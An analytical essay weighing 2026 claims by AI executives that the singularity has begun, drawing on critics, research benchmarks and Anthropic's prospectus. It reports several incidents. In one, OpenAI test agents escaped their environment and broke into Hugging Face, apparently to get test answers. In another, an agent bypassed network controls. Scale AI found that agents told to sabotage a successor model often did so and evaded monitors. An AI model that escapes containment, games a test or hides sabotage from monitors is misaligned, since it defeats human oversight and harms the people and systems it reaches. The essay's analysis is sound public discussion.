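Sam Altman of OpenAI made the first of these claims on 10 June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from which nothing can return, and Yudkowsky had used the phrase for Vinge's unpredictable future. Altman nevertheless made several predictions. He expected AI systems to start working out new insights in 2026, thought robots might be doing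 useful tasks by 2027, and wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Altman was more careful about Good's mechanism. AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he said this was not the same as a system updating its own code without people. Later in the essay he described progress as "one smooth curve", as Kurzweil does. Altman thus used all three ideas that Yudkowsky had wanted to keep separate, and did not say which had come true. Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument on social media about his claim and suggested that new research might support it.

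Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, in Business Standard, lists the 2026 claims in order. On 23 March Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he believed that AGI had effectively arrived. Shivam includes this among the claims, although AGI is a lower bar than the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Someone can hold both views if they think human-level machines need not set off an intelligence explosion.

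On 20 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described recent progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. Foothills come before the mountain, so he was making a forecast, and it does not conflict with Good or Vinge.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Three days later Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Neither man defined the word. Vinge expected the decisive event, the creation of a mind greater than ours, to surprise even the researchers involved. Musk's examples fit the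 expectation of surprise, but a surprising hack does not show that anyone has created such a mind.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did define the singularity. On 17 October he gave a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He said that researchers and novelists use the word for a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. "The singularity is here," he told them. In *Import AI 477*, the issue of his newsletter that prints the lecture, Clark (2026) says more cautiously that we are in its "early stages". He later repeated the claim in *Import AI 482*, where he names "the singularity which has already begun" as one inspiration for a short story.

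Clark quoted Vinge twice in the lecture, but his own account leaves out Vinge's main condition, that progress speeds up because an intelligence greater than ours is driving it. Clark imagines people still in charge, with the world's ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones. He also quoted Vinge's description of a point "where our models must be discarded", but then relied on a model Anthropic had used to simulate the economy under what he called "singularity-esque conditions". Anthropic found that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030.

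American output was about $30 trillion in 2025, so reaching that figure would take growth of roughly 8 per cent a year, including any inflation. China grew faster than that for much of the period from 1980 to 2010, which suggests that economists could follow such a boom with the tools they have. The forecast is still ambitious, because China was catching up with existing technology, whereas America would have to invent its own.

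By Clark's own account, Good's loop, in which machines build their successors unaided, had not closed either when he declared that the singularity had begun. In the issue before the lecture, he wrote that he had brought forward his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027.

Researchers can at least test Clark's definition. He said that research productivity had been falling in most countries for half a century. A sustained rise across several sciences would support his claim, and he could say how many more years of decline would make him withdraw it. Altman's version is harder to test. He wrote that in a singularity "wonders become routine", so if people notice nothing unusual, he can say he expected it to feel that way.

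### What the critics disputed

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by "singularity", so he tried several definitions. If the word means technology beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the machines off. If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil says, that has plainly not happened. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI should match the best human experts at everything. Marcus had a list of ten such tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-standard screenplay and making a Nobel-standard discovery. By his count, AI could do at most two.

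That is a good answer to anyone who claims Good's machine exists, although Marcus was judging his own bet. His point about control is weaker, because he says companies keep going mainly out of greed, which concedes that people may fail to stop something they could stop. He also cites employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This counts against Musk's promises of abundance, but not against Good, because a company could build an ultraintelligent machine before any employer had learned to use it.

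Marcus added that executives make outlandish claims as part of the job. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". They did have a financial interest in attracting investors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and investors expect OpenAI to follow next year. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed papers for a share sale.

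The speakers' financial interest in attracting investors makes their word weak evidence that the singularity has begun, though dismissing the claim for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy. Suppose an executive had a 90 per cent chance of announcing the singularity if it had begun and a 60 per cent chance if it had not, because the announcement attracts investors either way. Someone who had thought it 10 per cent likely that the singularity had begun should then raise that estimate to about 14 per cent on hearing the announcement. The case for the claim therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word.

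Other critics agreed that AI was improving quickly but denied that this showed the singularity had begun. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider. The distinction matters when interpreting the release figures that Forbes compiled and Shivam repeats. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next leading model and 73 to reach the one after that. By 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. But companies choose when to call something a new model, and they can shorten the gaps by releasing smaller improvements more often.

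Crowcroft agreed that AI was slowly starting to help write AI, but said that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have done so since the first compilers, the programs that turn written code into instructions for a machine. This is true, and it shows that a feedback loop need not run away, but it doesn't rule out that this one will. Compilers have never proposed experiments, and the more of the work AI takes over, the less we can infer from earlier tools.

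Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned against trusting the sense of living at a turning point, because an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. Kurzweil had conceded this about exponential curves in 2006, and Altman had made a similar observation in his essay to explain why the singularity would feel manageable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim. Altman had said in June 2026 that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If he expected that to take almost two more years, he can hardly have meant in July that machines were already designing better machines in the loop Good described.

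Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning as they work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on "their first day at the job". He also thought people might enter a singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole would feel nothing special at the horizon. However, a physicist can calculate where the horizon is from the black hole's mass, and researchers may similarly be able to identify when a singularity begins if they can agree on what to measure.

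Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, rejected the question of whether machines have overtaken people. They wrote that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Kelly made the same objection in 2017, and Chalmers's reply that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities needed to design better machines still applies. Riemer and Peter have a better case against Musk and Altman, who spoke as though everything had changed at once.

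### The argument from the Hugging Face attack

Only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman. He cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before the podcast. The company was testing how well its models, with safeguards deliberately reduced, could find and exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days. Barrat said that AI had "slipped from our control".

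Nearly everyone else reporters asked blamed the people who had set up the test. Crowcroft called it incompetence and said he and his colleagues had built systems that contain such programs for Britain's health service. Marcus pointed out that a person at OpenAI had started the exercise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge said the models had never departed from the goal of scoring well. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said that in a real singularity, AI would choose its own goals.

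These explanations answer the claim that a new kind of mind had woken up, but most of them do not refute Barrat's point about control. A machine can be out of control without having goals of its own, like a lorry with bad brakes on a hill. Still, the attack does not show that a singularity has begun. OpenAI contained its agents, and no machine in the episode designed a better one. Good's account of an intelligence explosion also does not require machines to choose their own goals, so one could happen and still fail Jackson's test.

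### How much of the research machines do

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on whether AI is improving itself. By its own index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. However, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and because it is about to sell shares, it has reasons to favour a high figure.

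Even taken at face value, 26 per cent still falls short of an explosion. If the index measures shares of working time, and Claude now does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old speed, the job takes 74 per cent as long as before, which makes research about 35 per cent faster. On the same generous assumption, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, if supervisors spend much of their day checking Claude's work.

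Anthropic's other reporting is consistent with this. In a system card, the safety report it publishes alongside a model, the company said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI. This statement is more credible than the index because it did not help promote the idea of a singularity. It also does not rule out a large speedup short of doubling.

Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. If progress were limited mainly by code, it should have sped up far more than it has. *AI 2027* had allowed for such a gap, because experiments also need scarce computing power.

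Several groups have therefore tried to measure AI's skill at research itself.

| Task | Best AI result | Human result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model's training code run faster | About 52 times faster | About 4 times faster | Anthropic |
| Closing the performance gap on a safety research problem | 97% of the gap | 23% in about a week | Anthropic |
| Improving models on 21 tasks, with $200 to spend on each | 58.8 points gained | 66.1 points gained | Outside researchers |
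| Working out what a picture or video implies | 53.6% correct | 93.1% correct | Two AI start-ups |

AI beat people on the tasks in Anthropic's tests but lost on the other tasks, partly because the tests left different work for people to do. In the safety experiment, Shivam reports, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and those steps may be much of the difficulty in real research. Anthropic concluded that its models still had large gaps in judging which goals to pursue, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

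The 21-task test, called FrontierML, left more decisions to the AI agent. The agent received a budget and a description of the task, and had to find data, rent computers and train a model. Claude Opus 5.5 needed $200 a task to do slightly better than a human researcher had done with $10, but a year or two earlier, few people would have thought of giving a program a budget.

Clark changed his predicted date for full self-improvement partly because of a third kind of test, TasteVal, which covers the part of research that people had considered most distinctively human. An AI system designs experiments on a fixed problem, interprets the results and decides what to try next. The testers compare its performance with that of 24 experts who had recently worked at leading laboratories and companies. Opus 5.5 did significantly better than the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. According to the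 testers, AI's score has doubled every three months since December 2025.

Clark reports that the uncertainty is wide. The testers expressed the model's advantage as a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model may be only slightly ahead. The test had only eight tasks, and the testers supplied the problems. If the doubling continues for another year, the score will be sixteen times as high and the margin of error will hardly matter. If it stops, the result will look like one more skill that machines acquired without an intelligence explosion.

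There is now little doubt that AI can answer hard scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 specialist questions, the top score rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent in October 2026. Clark's best example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems by physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the testers looked into its mistakes, its replies rejected several of the official answers, and in several cases the physicists found subtle errors in their own calculations. Its final score was 49 out of 50, or 98 per cent.

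Rechecking only the disputed answers can raise a score but rarely lower it. The bias is probably small here, since a model and a physicist would seldom make the same subtle mistake. A better reason for caution is that physicists had already found the 50 problems and judged them worth solving. The score is strong evidence that AI can speed up science, which is what Clark means by the word, but weaker evidence that AI can take over the research that would produce its successor.

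### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, nine days after the lecture, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it a better source than a podcast in that respect. The company described recursive self-improvement as something it was pursuing, which suggests that it had not yet achieved it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

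CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the prospectus's warning that models which help build later models could pass on their own flaws, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test them. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* adds that, according to the company, AI could evolve beyond what people can "understand and control". Anthropic used that phrase, which is close to the usual definition of the singularity, to describe a future danger.

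Outside researchers have found some support for the worry about hidden flaws. Scale AI, a company that tests models, asked AI agents to help train a successor and told them to secretly sabotage it. The agents planted the sabotage in 135 of 374 attempts (36 per cent), and automatic monitors missed many of the attacks when set to raise few false alarms. The experiment shows that the agents could sabotage a successor when instructed to, but not that they would do so without instructions.

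Readers can infer little from the length of the warnings alone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's prospectus. But Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies share sales, told CBS News that such lists are often long. They also give a company some protection, because an investor who has read a warning finds it harder to sue. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger, because it mentions human extinction only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary.

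### Are these believers complacent?

Altman's essay, published thirteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is the best evidence for the complacency charge. He listed making AI pursue what people want as the first problem to solve, but he also wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", and closed by hoping that humanity would pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects superintelligence, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

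In July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter, known as "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow. The signatories took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and wanted governments to be able to respond, which counts against the claims that believers are complacent or regard the outcome as beyond anyone's control. However, the letter asked governments only to prepare these measures, and most signatories do not decide what their companies release.

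Their employers went further in some ways. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some security tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

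Later that month OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models after another agent bypassed the company's network controls. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in tests.

Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they do not show that anyone was careful beforehand. The shelved model is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and gave up a product it could have sold.

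Other facts suggest the opposite. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That seems low for a company that warns of human extinction, though some safety work needs little computing power and one week may not be typical.

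Anthropic also told investors, in Mowshowitz's reading, that it would not slow down alone and that pacing would work only if the whole industry took part. A company might reason this way without being complacent if it feared that stopping alone would give its rivals the lead. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, described the same problem when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But if every company waits for the others, each can call for a slowdown indefinitely without giving anything up, and an outsider cannot tell which companies are worried and which are complacent.

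Clark's statements changed over the year. In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, he said that AI still had a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone on the planet. He thought that humanity would do better to slow down, but that competition between companies and countries would prevent it. By October he was asking for the slowdown he had said would not happen, which a fatalist would not do. Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports that on the day before his IMF lecture he called for the industry to pace its work and to develop and share technology for braking it, and said that companies should not make these decisions alone.

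Yet his IMF lecture was mostly about AI's benefits. He advised countries to build laboratories, robots and electricity supplies so that they could profit from AI. Doing so would also create customers for companies like his. He ended by discussing the need for rules and restraint, saying that people would have to go "slowly and deliberately" in developing the technology. He was open about the emphasis on benefits, and promised in the newsletter to write more about the risks. A few issues later he reported the sabotage experiment.

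Clark may have thought that finance ministers would stop listening if he opened with extinction, or he may have had the share sale in mind. Outsiders cannot tell, so his choice of emphasis is poor evidence of what he believes. Spending is easier to track than motives, but according to Hindustan Times, the draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying how much Anthropic spends on it. If the company published that figure every year, readers could see whether spending on safety grows as fast as spending on the models.
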